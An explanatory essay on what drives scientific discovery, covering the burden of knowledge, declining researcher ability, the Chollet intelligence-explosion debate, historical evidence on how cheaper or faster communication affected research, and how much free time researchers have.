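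Each generation of inventors also has to learn more before it can add anything, as the economist Benjamin Jones argued in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). Inventors can study for longer, which shortens their working lives, or learn a narrower field, which forces them to work in teams. His data on individual inventors fit both responses. Over time, the age at first patent rose, and inventors became more specialized and more likely to have collaborators. Specialization and teamwork were also greater in fields with more prior knowledge to master.

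Artificial minds avoid this difficulty more clearly than any other that human researchers face. A developer trains a model once, and every copy starts with what the model has learned, whereas each human student has to start again. Training still costs more as knowledge grows, but the cost no longer rises with the number of researchers. A single model can also know several specialties that would otherwise require a team.

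Average ability may also fall as research expands. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) found that the share of American workers doing research had tripled since the 1960s. If the people best suited to research enter it first, expansion must bring in people who are less suited to it. Ekerdt and Wu inferred ability from earnings. Researchers who moved to other work earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that people at the margin of the profession are less able than average. Earnings among researchers also became more unequal, as expected if the range of ability widened. In a model fitted to these patterns, average ability fell by 49 percent between 1960 and 2017. Nearly all of that decline came from the growth of college education, while entry into research became slightly more selective among graduates.

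This fall would end once the share of workers in research stopped rising, so it shouldn't count as part of β. After removing it, Ekerdt and Wu predict long-run growth 1.85 times as high as the usual method predicts, or about half a percentage point more a year. The same correction would reduce Bloom's economy-wide β from 3.1 to about 1.7.

Earnings may not reflect how well someone does research, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. In the paper's appendix, updated in July 2026, Ekerdt and Wu report that a younger generation of scientists and engineers scored lower on an aptitude test than an older one, with no such decline among other workers. Patents by inventors who started in the 2010s also received about 43 percent fewer citations than patents granted in the same year to inventors who started in the 1980s. Ekerdt and Wu caution that the burden of knowledge could explain part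 of this gap, since inventors who need longer to learn their field would also look less productive early in their careers.

Copies of a single model do not have this problem, because the hundred-thousandth is as able as the first. So for artificial researchers β is probably lower than 3.1, and perhaps lower than 1.7 once the burden of knowledge is also gone. It would not be zero, because easy discoveries are still made first.

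### A tenfold rise in effort

Suppose that λ is 1 and β is 3, close to the estimate for the whole economy, and that A is growing by 1 percent a year. Research effort then rises tenfold overnight and stays at the new level. Growth immediately jumps to 10 percent. Since effort is now constant, the growth rate from then on depends only on A:

growth rate of A = 10% × (A(0)/A(t))³

Solving this for A gives

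A(t)/A(0) = (1 + 0.3t)^(1/3)

where t is the number of years since the increase. The growth rate after t years is 10 percent divided by (1 + 0.3t). The table compares this with what would have happened if effort had stayed at its old level or had grown by 3 percent a year, the pace that keeps growth at 1 percent.

| Years | Growth rate after tenfold rise | Stock after tenfold rise | Stock with old effort | Stock with effort growing 3% a year |
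|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 2.5% | 1.59 | 1.09 | 1.11 |
| 30 | 1% | 2.15 | 1.24 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 0.3% | 3.14 | 1.59 | 2.72 |

The growth rate falls from 10 percent to 2.5 percent in the first ten years. After thirty years, it is back at 1 percent, and the stock is about 2.15 times its starting size. The one-time increase in effort produces a large speed-up, but steady increases would catch up after about 120 years because they continue.

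With λ at 1, ten times the effort produces in ten years exactly what the original effort would have produced in a hundred, so the figure 1.59 appears twice in the table. But effort grew steadily over the last century, and a century of 1 percent growth multiplies the stock by 2.72. Matching that in ten years would take about 64 times the original effort. Forecasts of a "compressed century" can mean a century of research at constant effort or at growing effort, and on these numbers the second requires more than six times as many researchers as the first.

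A lower β would make the speed-up last longer. With β at 1.7, growth would still be about 3.7 percent after ten years and would take a little over fifty years to return to 1 percent. If λ were 0.5, growth would initially jump to only 3.2 percent.

### Chollet's argument

The AI researcher François Chollet reached a similar conclusion without using economics. In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), he argued that science already improves itself, since it produces better tools for doing science, yet its progress does not explode. The number of researchers doubles every 15 to 20 years and their computers have become vastly faster, but he judged that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. He attributed this to easy problems being solved first, larger fields being harder to coordinate, and researchers spending longer in training. In an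 AI Podcast interview, *François Chollet*, he added that experiments now need far more expensive equipment because people have already done the cheaper ones.

In an earlier post, *The Singularity is not coming*, Chollet applied the same reasoning to machines. He predicted that an AI trying to improve itself would soon stagnate unless it received exponentially more computing power, in which case it might make linear progress.

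Some of Chollet's critics denied that progress is linear. *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, a blog essay, argues that civilization is already progressing exponentially. *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017), another response, shares some of Chollet's doubts but argues that progress has become much faster as more of the economy depends on moving information instead of goods.

Much of this disagreement is again about units. Charles Jones's favorite chart shows American income per person growing by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. That growth is a straight line on a scale where each step up the axis is a doubling, so Chollet could fairly call it linear, but on an ordinary scale it is an exponential curve that ends nearly twenty times as high as it began. Either way, exponentially growing effort produced constant percentage growth, which is what Jones's equation predicts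 for any β above zero. Jones draws a partly pessimistic lesson from the chart. Electricity, antibiotics and computers did not lift the economy above the line, so AI may be only the latest big idea needed to stay on it. He still finds it plausible that AI will break the pattern over the next 25 years.

Some work on computing supports Chollet's view. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy considered whether designing machines resembles chess, where exponentially more computing power brings only linear improvement. If a machine's intelligence grows at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its current intelligence, then after time T it has grown roughly as T log T, barely faster than linearly. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper against the singularity hypothesis cites findings by Neil Thompson and colleagues that exponential improvements in hardware produced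 linear gains in performance. But chess ratings are themselves logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds.

In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky accepts the historical record but questions what it implies for machines. He said he would now ask more generally how the power of a thinking system grows with its resources and with further work on its design. The history of science gives only part of the answer. Over the past century, new discoveries did little to increase the number of scientists, which depended on birth rates, schools and budgets. An AI that improves AI software increases its own research effort with every success, so not all of the growth has to come from outside. Whether that is enough depends on whether r is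 above 1, and estimates for AI software range from below 1 to above it.

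## How the speed and reach of communication affect discovery

In the idea production function, A includes everything that anyone knows, even if other researchers haven't heard of it. Paul Romer, whose growth model Jones revised, assumed that "anyone engaged in research has free access to the entire stock of knowledge". The economist Sifan Zhou quotes this and objects that access is highly imperfect, since knowledge passes more easily between people who are near each other.

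Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, in a journal that went to more than a hundred libraries and learned societies. Hardly anyone used the laws to make further discoveries until 1900, when several botanists reached similar results on their own.

### What communication changes in the formula

A researcher can combine two distant ideas only after coming across both. Let u be the share of the stock that a typical researcher can find and understand, so that uA is the usable stock. Simply replacing A with uA in the formula doesn't work, because Bloom's figures for the whole economy imply a φ of about −2, and a negative φ would then mean that better-informed researchers discover less.

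The problem is that φ combines the help and the hindrance that come from earlier discoveries, and whether researchers have heard of those discoveries matters only for the help. If a stands for the strength of the help and b for the strength of the hindrance, then

dA/dt = θ L^λ (uA)^a A^(−b), where φ = a − b

If a is 0.5 and u rises from 0.1 to 0.4, new ideas arrive twice as fast. But u cannot rise above 1, so better communication can make research at most 3.2 times as fast as at 0.1. The difficulty exponent β also stays the same, so better access to existing ideas gives only a one-time speed-up.

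Correcting errors also increases the amount of usable knowledge. A false result can waste months of other people's work and make them distrust related results that are sound. It does less damage if someone who can recognize the error reads it early.

Communication can also raise the duplication exponent λ, because groups that know each other's plans can divide a problem instead of racing to solve it. If λ rises from 0.5 to 0.7, ten times the effort yields 5 times as many ideas a year instead of 3.2 times as many. This gain can last, because a higher λ raises the return to research, r, which in turn raises the growth rate that a steadily expanding research workforce can sustain.

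Communication also brings problems to the people best able to solve them, as in Petty's great city, where people can find help with even the oddest project. These solvers get more done per hour, so a better match counts as more research effort, L.

### Cheap letters

The benefits of communication are hard to measure because productive researchers seek each other out. A column at the economics site VoxEU gives the example of the physicists behind the quantum revolution, who mostly cited one another. Physicists who cite the newest important work write more hit papers, but this may be because they are skilled and well connected. Economists therefore look for events that changed how easily researchers could communicate, for reasons unrelated to the research.

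The 1840 reform of the British post was one such event. The Post Office had previously charged by distance. A single-sheet letter cost 4 pence for up to 15 miles and 10 pence for 120 to 170 miles, and the recipient usually paid. From January 10, 1840, a letter of up to half an ounce could go anywhere in the country for a penny. The price of a three-sheet letter from London to Edinburgh fell from 39.5 pence, or 10 to 20 percent of a professor's daily wage, to 2 pence. People in Great Britain posted 73 million letters in 1839 and 151 million in 1840.

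Hanlon, Heblich and colleagues (2022), in *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, used the fact that the 1840 reform cut postage most between distant places. They worked out where contributors to the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions* and the living scientists they cited lived, for the ten years before and after the reform. Before 1840, if postage between two towns was 10 percent higher, scientists there cited each other about 11 percent less. After 1840, the gap for the same towns was a little over 3 percent, about 70 percent smaller. A stricter analysis, which uses only changes within each pair of towns, also shows a large effect, but it has just 345 observations.

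Hanlon and colleagues also looked at patents, because a patent is at least a claim to a new idea, whereas a citation shows that an existing one traveled. They calculated how much the reform improved each town's access to potential correspondents. Patents rose by an additional 2.2 to 3.3 percent where the improvement was one standard deviation larger. These estimates are significant only at the 10 percent level and exclude London, which produced far more patents than any other town. Other ways of calculating access gave effects up to almost four times as large.

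Comparisons between towns also miss any benefit that all the towns shared. In the simplest version of the analysis, patents outside London rose by about 80 percent from one decade to the next. Cheap postage may have contributed to this rise, but so may population growth and court rulings that made patents more attractive. The reform's true effect on invention could therefore be well above 3 percent.

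Some of the benefit would not appear in citations or patents. Cheap postage let John Henslow, a friend and mentor of Charles Darwin, divide a farming experiment among many people. He circulated 100 copies of the instructions, and in 1843 he wrote that he could never have kept up the resulting correspondence without the penny post.

### Scientists in opposing camps

The First World War split scientists into hostile camps. For years after it ended, Allied scientists kept Germans and others from the Central Powers out of international associations and conferences. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, found that after 1914, scientists cited less recent work from abroad and the titles of their papers grew less similar.

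Iaria and colleagues tested whether this isolation reduced discovery by comparing scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on leading research from home. They report that the scientists who had relied on foreign work went on to publish fewer papers in top journals and produced less research that earned Nobel nominations. These scientists also introduced fewer new scientific words, including words that later appeared in patents.

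The comparison controls for effects the war had on all scientists equally, such as taking them away from their laboratories, but not for harm that fell mainly on fields with strong foreign ties. It may also overstate the benefit of new connections, because a scientist who has built a career around foreign journals loses more when they stop arriving than a newcomer would gain by subscribing.

Productivity fell twice as much for scientists who relied on the top 1 percent of research as for those who relied on the top 3 percent. An unweighted share such as u is too simple because some ideas matter far more than others. A connection that delivers only the few best papers may be worth more than one that delivers all the others.

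### Email and air travel

BITNET, an early computer network, gave American universities email in the 1980s. In *Restructuring Research*, Agrawal and Goldfarb (2008) used its spread to study how connecting to the network affected collaboration between universities, based on papers in seven leading engineering journals. A connection made two universities about 40 percent more likely to collaborate. Medium-ranked universities gained most, chiefly by working more with top-ranked ones, and the effect was greatest when the medium-ranked and top-ranked universities were in the same place. Agrawal and Goldfarb suggest that email helped universities specialize, with each taking the parts of a project it did best.

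Joint papers could increase simply because people add more names to work they would have done anyway. Patents offer some evidence against this. *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation* (Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger, 2022) found that inventors with university connections patented substantially more after BITNET arrived. The increase came from new teams and from inventions closely related to science. Corporate inventors without university connections did not patent more, nor did inventors in areas far from science. A general boom in invention would probably have affected both groups as well.

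Jet airliners made it quicker to meet in person. *The Creation and Diffusion of Knowledge* (Pauly and Stipanicic, 2024) reconstructs the American flight network from old airline schedules. Between 1951 and 1966, travel time between places more than 2,000 kilometers apart fell an average of 41 percent. The paper attributes 33 percent of the increase in knowledge flows, measured by patent citations, to faster travel; a later version puts the share at 30 percent. Places also created more new knowledge, and invention shifted toward the South and West. However, airlines chose where to fly jets and may have favored cities that were already growing.

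In an appendix, Pauly and Stipanicic separate two elasticities that other studies tend to combine. One measures how knowledge flows respond to travel time, and the other measures how new discoveries respond to accessible knowledge. The overall effect is their product. For example, if a 10 percent cut in travel time increased accessible knowledge by 3 percent, and each 1 percent increase in accessible knowledge raised discovery by 0.5 percent, discovery would rise by only 1.5 percent. This may be why the penny post had a strong effect on citations but a much weaker one on patents.

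The expansion of Southwest, a low-cost American airline, made travel cheaper without making it much faster. Catalini, Fons-Rosen and Gaulé (2020) found in *How Do Travel Costs Shape Collaboration?* that fares fell by 17 to 19 percent when Southwest entered a route. The distance passengers flew and the share of direct flights did not change, and the number of transfers barely changed. Joint papers among 758 pairs of chemists at distant universities then rose by 30 to 110 percent. The researchers found no sign of an increase before Southwest arrived, or on routes that it abandoned within two years.

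The percentage is large because the starting point was low. An average pair wrote about one joint paper every nine years, so the middle of the range is roughly one additional paper per pair every fourteen years. All 758 pairs had written together at some point, though the result held when Catalini and colleagues added a sample of pairs who never did.

Some of the new long-distance papers replaced other work. When flights became cheaper, the more productive chemists wrote about half as many papers with less productive colleagues in their own departments. Those colleagues wrote more with each other, and local collaboration rose slightly overall. So the count of long-distance papers overstates how much research was added. The new partnerships may still have been better matched, since chemists' long-distance papers received 6 to 7 percent more citations than their local ones.

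### Speed, cost or reach

The postal reform and Southwest's expansion are mainly evidence about cost. Postage became cheaper immediately in 1840, while any gain in speed came indirectly, as the larger volume of letters led to more frequent deliveries. Jets are the best evidence about speed, because a federal board regulated American air fares at the time and airlines could not freely cut them. BITNET made contact faster, cheaper and more convenient at the same time, so the effects of these changes cannot be separated.

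In most of these cases, though, lower cost or higher speed seems to have mattered because it extended people's reach. After 1840, citations rose most between towns where postage had been highest. Cheaper flights nearly doubled joint papers between chemists in different branches, while those between chemists in the same branch rose by about 40 percent. The flights helped most when both chemists were more productive than their local colleagues. The war hurt scientists most when it cut them off from the best work abroad. These results fit the idea that people gain most from contact that brings them something they cannot find nearby.

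BITNET's effect on universities in the same place is an exception. Their engineers could already meet, and email presumably made it easier to keep a project going between meetings. Meeting in person also seems to help people who already have email. Chemists had it for much of the period in which Southwest expanded, and cheaper flights still led to more joint work. Catalini and colleagues cite other evidence that online contact often complements meeting in person instead of replacing it.

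In all these cases, contact was slow or expensive enough that people did without it. The cases therefore don't show what happens when a message that used to take a minute takes a thousandth of a second.

### When more contact makes a group worse

In *Partial Connectivity Increases Cultural Accumulation Within Groups* (2016), Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd tested whether groups make the most progress when every member is connected to every other. Groups of players combined ingredients in a computer game to develop a medicine. They could improve it along two separate lines, and the best recipes required products from both.

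In some groups, every player could learn from all the others. These players copied whoever was doing best, so they soon all worked along one of the two lines and had nothing from the other to combine with it. Groups of the same size that were only partly connected kept more varied recipes, and some eventually combined the two lines. None of the fully connected groups produced the most complicated medicines.

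The political scientists David Lazer and Allan Friedman had found a similar effect in a simulation, described in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007). They gave 100 simulated problem-solvers a task with 20 yes-or-no choices, which allows about a million solutions. In each round, a problem-solver looked at the solutions of those it was connected to and copied the best one if it was better than its own. Otherwise, it changed one of its own choices and kept the change if the result improved.

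On a complex task, the value of each choice depends on several others, so a solution can be better than every solution that differs from it in one choice and still be far from the best overall. When all 100 problem-solvers were connected to one another, they quickly adopted a fairly good solution and stopped improving. When they formed a line in which each could see only its neighbors, good solutions spread slowly, and the others had time to find better ones. The connected group was ahead early on, but the line eventually found better solutions. On a simple task, where improvements in single choices always lead to the best solution, both groups eventually found it, and the connected group was faster.

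Lazer and Friedman's problem-solvers could always tell which of two solutions was better. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman studied what happens when they can't. For example, doctors might know how often an old treatment works but not whether a new one is slightly better. Each doctor uses the treatment that seems better, sees the results of the doctors they are connected to, and revises their beliefs. Only doctors who use the new treatment produce evidence about it.

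An unlucky run of early results can make a new treatment look worse than it is. If every doctor sees those results, they may all give the treatment up at once, and then nobody produces the evidence that would correct the mistake. If the doctors form a ring and see only their two neighbors' results, the misleading results spread slowly, and some doctors continue with the treatment long enough to find out that it works. In Zollman's simulations, sparse networks reached the right answer more often than dense ones but took longer.

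In a later paper, *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Zollman used the history of stomach ulcers as an example. After a large study in the 1950s found no bacteria in the stomach, most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and turned out to be right. Zollman also showed that well-connected scientists can avoid dropping a correct idea too early if they start with strong and differing opinions, because it takes more evidence to make them all give up. Limited contact and strong initial opinions each helped, but together they kept scientists in disagreement for too long.

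It is uncertain how often this happens outside such models. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), by Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor, varies the parameters of Zollman's model and finds that sparse networks have a clear advantage only on hard questions, where the two options differ very little and researchers are few or collect little data. In *Collaborative Learning in Networks* (2012), Winter Mason and Duncan Watts tested people instead of simulated agents. Groups of 16 searched a hidden map for oil. The map was complex enough that sparse networks should have done better, but the well-connected groups did better.

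More contact should therefore help when researchers can check results easily and small improvements add up. It is riskier when evidence is weak or when a field has several rival approaches that take years to evaluate. In the idea production function, contact raises λ if researchers who learn what others are doing work on something else, and lowers it if they join the others. A funder can keep the benefit and limit the harm by sharing all results while paying some people to continue with unpopular approaches.

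### When reading sets the limit

Faster delivery speeds up an exchange only by reducing the time messages spend in transit. Suppose two researchers correspond, and each letter takes two days to arrive and ten days to read and act on. A letter and its reply take 24 days. Even instant delivery would only reduce that to 20 days, allowing them to exchange a fifth more letters in a year.

Researchers with more colleagues need more time to read their work. Suppose each person in a field has 160 working hours a month and writes one report a month, which takes a colleague an hour to read. In a field of 40 people, everyone can read everything and still have about 120 hours for research, or 4,800 hours for the whole field. With 80 people, the total is 6,400 hours. With 120 people, each has only 40 hours left, and the total is back to 4,800. With 160 people, reading takes up all the working hours and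 leaves none for research.

Long before that point, people read selectively. If each person reads 40 reports a month however large the field is, the share of new work they see falls from all of it in a field of 40 to 1 percent in a field of 4,000. Sending the other 99 percent faster or more cheaply doesn't help. In the formula, u falls as the field grows, even though everything is available to everyone.

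Choosing collaborators better helps, and there seems to be room for improvement even among nearby colleagues. Catalini and colleagues cite an experiment by Kevin Boudreau and others in which researchers at one institution attended a 90-minute information-sharing session. Those who met there became 75 percent more likely to apply for a grant together. They could easily have contacted each other at any time, but they had not known whom to contact.

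In *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers. In larger fields, citations went disproportionately to papers that were already famous, and new papers were less likely to join them. Chu and Evans suggest that overloaded readers fall back on well-known work, which makes it hard for a new idea to get attention. A large field whose members can read anything may then settle too early on what looks best, like Lazer and Friedman's fully connected group.

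Faster reading would not necessarily remove this limit. If everyone in the example read ten times as fast but also wrote ten times as many reports, each person would still spend an hour a month reading each colleague's work, and total research time would still peak at 80 people.

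## What free time contributes to discovery

In the first chapter of the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle wrote that the sciences that serve neither pleasure nor need arose first in places where some people had leisure. He thought mathematics began in Egypt because the priests there did not have to work for a living. About a century earlier, Herodotus had given a different explanation. When the Nile washed away part of a farmer's field, the king sent surveyors to measure the loss so he could lower the tax, and Herodotus supposed that geometry came from their work.

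The surviving Egyptian texts fit Herodotus's account better than Aristotle's. The Rhind papyrus, a scribe's mathematical handbook from about 1550 BC, deals mostly with practical problems, such as dividing loaves and calculating how much grain a store holds. But Aristotle was partly right, because although the scribes had work to do, they were free from farming and ate grain that other people had grown.

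### Three things called free time

In one sense, people have free time when others grow their food and they can do something else for a living. In a narrower sense, it is the hours a modern researcher has left for research after teaching, meetings and paperwork. Writers on creativity often use the term for unplanned time, when people can explore without a task or deadline.

Splitting the number of thinkers into its parts shows where each kind belongs:

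research effort = population × share freed from producing food × share of those who take up discovery × research hours each × work done per hour

Freeing people from farming raises the second factor, and reducing their other duties raises the fourth, so both increase research effort directly. Unplanned time adds no research effort, because it uses hours already counted in the formula. Supporters claim that an hour of free exploration produces better ideas than an hour of assigned work, which would raise θ, the yield of a given effort. A company that lets its engineers spend one day in five on their own projects gives up a fifth of their planned work, so it gains only if the free day produces more than the day it replaces.

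Free time is the least tested of the three drivers. Economists can study the effects of communication using a postal reform, a war and the spread of an airline. For free time, they have one large study of college holidays, which measured crowdfunding campaigns, and some surveys in which researchers estimated their own hours.

### From farm work to research

Around 1800, roughly three-quarters of American workers farmed. Fewer than 2% do now, so the share available for other work has risen about fourfold and can hardly rise further. Only about 1% of American workers do research, so nearly all the labor that left farming went into something other than research.

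Some of the people with the most leisure discovered little. In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), the economist Thorstein Veblen argued that the rich used their free time to show that they did not need to work. In his account, they learned dead languages and bred racehorses, and avoided anything useful because it would have looked like labor. Charles Darwin is the standard counterexample. He wrote that he had ample leisure because he never had to earn a living, and he spent it studying barnacles, pigeons and the origin of species.

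The economic historian Joel Mokyr attributes the difference to culture. In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), he argues that in the two centuries before the industrial revolution, educated Europeans came to believe that studying nature could improve everyday life and began to admire those who did. On this view, leisure leads to discovery only where people think useful knowledge is worth having. The explanation fits both Darwin and the racehorse breeders in Veblen, but it is hard to test, because a society that profits from discoveries will probably also come to value them more.

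Ester Boserup, a Danish economist, gave the main argument against leisure as a source of discovery in *The Conditions of Agricultural Growth* (1965). She held that farmers change their methods when a growing population leaves them short of land. They rest the soil for fewer years, so they have to weed, manure and plow it. These methods produce more food per acre but often less per hour of work, so farmers have no reason to use them while land is plentiful. In her account, people improve farming when they have less free time, and the new methods reduce their free time further.

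Boserup's argument is stronger for the use of ideas than for their discovery. Many of the farmers she describes already knew the more laborious methods and adopted them when they had to, which added no new ideas. Pressure can also determine which problems people work on, as it did for the Egyptian surveyors, without giving people more time to solve them.

Even in a rich country, many people who could invent never start. In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?*, Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2017) linked patents to tax records for 1.2 million inventors. Children from the richest 1 percent of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes, and the gaps by race and gender were similarly large. Early test scores explained relatively little of these gaps, but growing up around inventors made a child more likely to become one. Bell's group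 calculated that the United States would have about four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from poorer families invented at the rate of white men from well-off families.

Bell and colleagues found that women and people from poor families were just as scarce among the most successful inventors as among inventors in general. If barriers had kept out only the least promising people, those from these groups who did become inventors should be unusually good, and so make up a larger share of the most successful. The finding therefore suggests that many of the missing inventors, whom Bell and colleagues call "lost Einsteins", would have done important work, although Ekerdt and Wu found that the additional researchers were less able when American research expanded. As children, the missing inventors lacked contact with people who invent, so a society could free them from every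 other duty and still lose most of them as inventors.

### How much of a researcher's week goes to research

The Federal Demonstration Partnership, an association of American research institutions and federal agencies, has surveyed researchers three times about paperwork. *The FDP Faculty Burden Survey* (Rockwell, 2009) reports that the association invited 23,325 full-time faculty members who led federally funded projects to take the first survey. Those who answered said that meeting requirements took 42 percent of their time for such projects. *2012 Faculty Workload Survey* (Schneider, Ness and colleagues, 2014) found the same percentage among 13,453 researchers seven years after the first survey. The figure in the third survey was 44.3 percent, according to *Federal Demonstration Partnership (FDP)* (Leonard, 2020), a presentation to faculty at Virginia Commonwealth University.

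Respondents estimated these figures from memory. Only 26 percent of the researchers invited in 2012 replied, and people who resent paperwork may have been more likely to answer a survey about it. The figures also apply only to federally funded research, which took up about three-quarters of the respondents' research time.

"Administration" is a loose term here because it includes some work that is part of research. In the 2012 survey, writing grant proposals took 15.4 percent of research time and writing reports took 7.6 percent, together more than half of the time counted as administration. A scientist who writes a proposal has to work out what to test and how, so some of that time is spent on research. Other requirements protect patients and laboratory animals. The National Academies' *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (2025) calls for much less paperwork but accepts that publicly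 funded research needs careful oversight.

Suppose nevertheless that all of it could go. If 44.3 percent of research time goes to requirements, 55.7 percent remains for research. Removing the requirements would raise active research time by

0.443 ÷ 0.557 = 0.80

or about 80 percent. Researchers themselves expected much less. Those in the 2012 survey thought that enough administrative help could reduce the share from 42 percent to about 31, or free about four hours a week. Active research time would then rise by about a fifth.

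Professors also spend only part of their time on research. According to Inside Iowa State's *Report shows how a faculty work week is spent* (2019), tenured and tenure-track professors work an average of 54.8 hours a week and spend 21.6 of them on research and creative work. If requirements also take 44.3 percent of that research time, about 12 hours are left for active research. The table shows how far free time could raise that number. Its figures are rough because they combine surveys of different people.

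| What changes | Active research per week | Multiple of present time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 hours | 1 |
| As much administrative help as researchers think useful | 15 hours | 1.2 |
| No administration | 22 hours | 1.8 |
| No administration, teaching or other duties | 55 hours | 4.6 |
| Research during every hour of the week | 168 hours | 14 |

No person could achieve the increase in the table's last row, which is still smaller than the 23-fold rise in American research effort since the 1930s. The number of thinkers has no limit comparable to the 168 hours in a week. Some of the gains in the table would also reduce the number of thinkers later, because professors who stopped teaching would train no new researchers.

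Artificial researchers could work around the clock, but this would increase research effort only once. After that, further growth would have to come from more machines or faster ones.

The effect on discovery would also fade. If the duplication exponent λ is 1 and the difficulty exponent β is 3, as in the earlier example of a tenfold rise in effort, abolishing all administration would raise the growth rate of the stock of ideas from 1 percent a year to 1.8 percent. Growth would fall back to 1 percent after about fifteen years.

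### When scientists lost their time

The COVID-19 pandemic took research time away from a great many scientists at once. For *Quantifying the Immediate Effects of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Scientists*, Myers, Tham and colleagues (2020) surveyed 4,535 lead researchers in the United States and Europe in April 2020. Their average working week had fallen from 61.4 hours to 54.4. Research time fell most, by 24.4 percent, while teaching time hardly changed.

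Laboratory fields such as biochemistry lost 30 to 40 percent of their research time, while mathematics and economics lost the least. Scientists with a child under five lost 15.8 percentage points more than otherwise similar colleagues, the largest difference Myers and colleagues found for any personal characteristic.

On average, the scientists surveyed expected to publish 13 percent fewer papers in 2020 and 2021 because of the pandemic. This is about half the percentage fall in their research hours, but the ratio cannot be used to estimate how much output falls when research time does. The figure for hours covers a few weeks, while the forecast covers two years and was made without knowing how long the closures would last. Closed laboratories would also have reduced output even if everyone had kept working.

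*Loss of New Ideas* (Gao, Yin and colleagues, 2021) reports a second survey, which asked 6,982 lead researchers the same questions in January 2021. By then, total working time had recovered to within 4.3 percent of its pre-pandemic level. Scientists who had not worked on COVID had 9 percent fewer publications in 2020 than in 2019, but they started 36 percent fewer new projects. Scientists in the sample normally started about three projects a year, so this was a loss of roughly one project each.

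Lost hours may explain some of this, since the project count covers all of 2020 and the recovery in hours was measured only in January 2021. But they don't explain why new projects fell by similar amounts in almost every field, even though chemists had lost far more research time than mathematicians in the spring. Gao and colleagues suspect causes common to all fields, such as stress and the lack of meetings in person. First-time pairs of coauthors also became about 5 percent less common on papers unrelated to COVID. The evidence is correlational, but it suggests that scientists need contact as well as time to start something new.

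### Unplanned time

Agrawal, Catalini and colleagues (2018), in *Slack Time and Innovation*, studied what people do when their ordinary obligations pause. In their model, the value of a project is the quality of the idea multiplied by the effort that goes into it:

v = q × e

During term, students give up class or study time for every hour they spend on their own projects. During a break they give up less, so they put more effort into each idea, and the good ones turn out better. They also have less reason to drop weak ideas. The model therefore predicts that breaks produce more high-quality projects and more low-quality ones.

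To test this, the researchers collected 165,410 projects that people in the United States posted on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter between 2009 and 2015. They used the holiday calendars of 200 leading colleges to compare, within each of about 10,000 cities, weeks when a local college was on break with weeks when it was not. They adjusted for differences between cities and for changes that affected all cities in the same week.

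A college break raised a city's weekly number of projects by 0.024. Agrawal and colleagues report this as a 45 percent increase, because the average across all cities and weeks was 0.052. But most of those cities have no leading college and hardly ever produce a project. Cities with a college on break averaged almost 0.4 projects in those weeks, so the break raised their total by only about 6 percent. The effect on students was presumably larger, since most people in those cities were not on holiday.

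Several checks support the view that free time caused the increase. Technology projects rose when top engineering schools were on break, and art projects did not. Breaks at art, design, film and theater schools showed the opposite pattern, though the evidence there is weaker. Projects also increased when snow closed colleges without much warning. The number of projects did not dip just before or after holidays, as it would have if students had merely moved their projects to a more convenient week.

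The researchers then sorted projects into 15 levels by how much money they raised. During breaks, people launched more projects at the lowest level, fewer at the next five and more at the top levels, much as the model predicts. But money raised measures what backers liked, and a popular project such as a board game can add little to the stock of ideas. The increase in total funding was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, although it was clearer in an analysis that gave less weight to a few very large campaigns.

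The study also cannot show whether unplanned hours are better than planned ones, because nobody recorded how long the creators worked. In an earlier working paper, Agrawal and colleagues concluded that their results fit a more mundane explanation than creativity, which is that a break gives people time for the planning, promotion and administration needed to launch a campaign. They did not rule out that free time also helps people come up with ideas.

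Breaks may help partly because they give several people uninterrupted free time at once. Projects posted during breaks had larger teams with more varied skills. Agrawal and colleagues point out that Google has moved from letting employees spend a fifth of their time on their own ideas to giving some teams long blocks away from regular work. Selection also matters, since after Kickstarter tightened its requirements in two categories, the best-funded projects made up a larger share of those posted in these categories during breaks.

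### Where extra free time goes

Clay Shirky's *Cognitive Surplus* (2010) makes the most ambitious version of the free-time argument. Shirky estimated that the world's educated people had more than a trillion free hours a year. Writing all of Wikipedia had taken about 100 million hours by then, while Americans watched about 200 billion hours of television every year, enough for 2,000 Wikipedias. Shirky hypothesized that the internet would lead people to spend part of their free time making things together instead of watching television.

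Only a tiny fraction of the world's free time has gone into shared projects, but Shirky was right that even this much can produce something remarkable. Volunteers have classified galaxies for astronomers, and players of the computer game Foldit helped work out the structure of a viral protein in 2011. *Crowd science user contribution patterns and their implications* (Henry Sauermann and Chiara Franzoni, 2015) examined seven volunteer science projects and found that most people took part only once and a small minority did most of the work. The number of active editors on the English Wikipedia peaked in 2007. Americans still watch more than two and a half hours of television a day, about as much as when Shirky wrote.

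Professional researchers might spend only some of any extra free time on research. In the survey *Advancing science or advancing careers?*, almost 80 percent of full-time researchers said they worked more than 40 hours a week, and respondents wished they had more time for research. But when Interfolio, a company that sells software to universities, asked faculty members what they would do with more free time, 51 percent of those who answered said they would spend it on students and 19 percent on research or creative work. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a company's customer survey and the pandemic had just increased the demands of teaching, but it suggests that many academics have other things they would like to do better.

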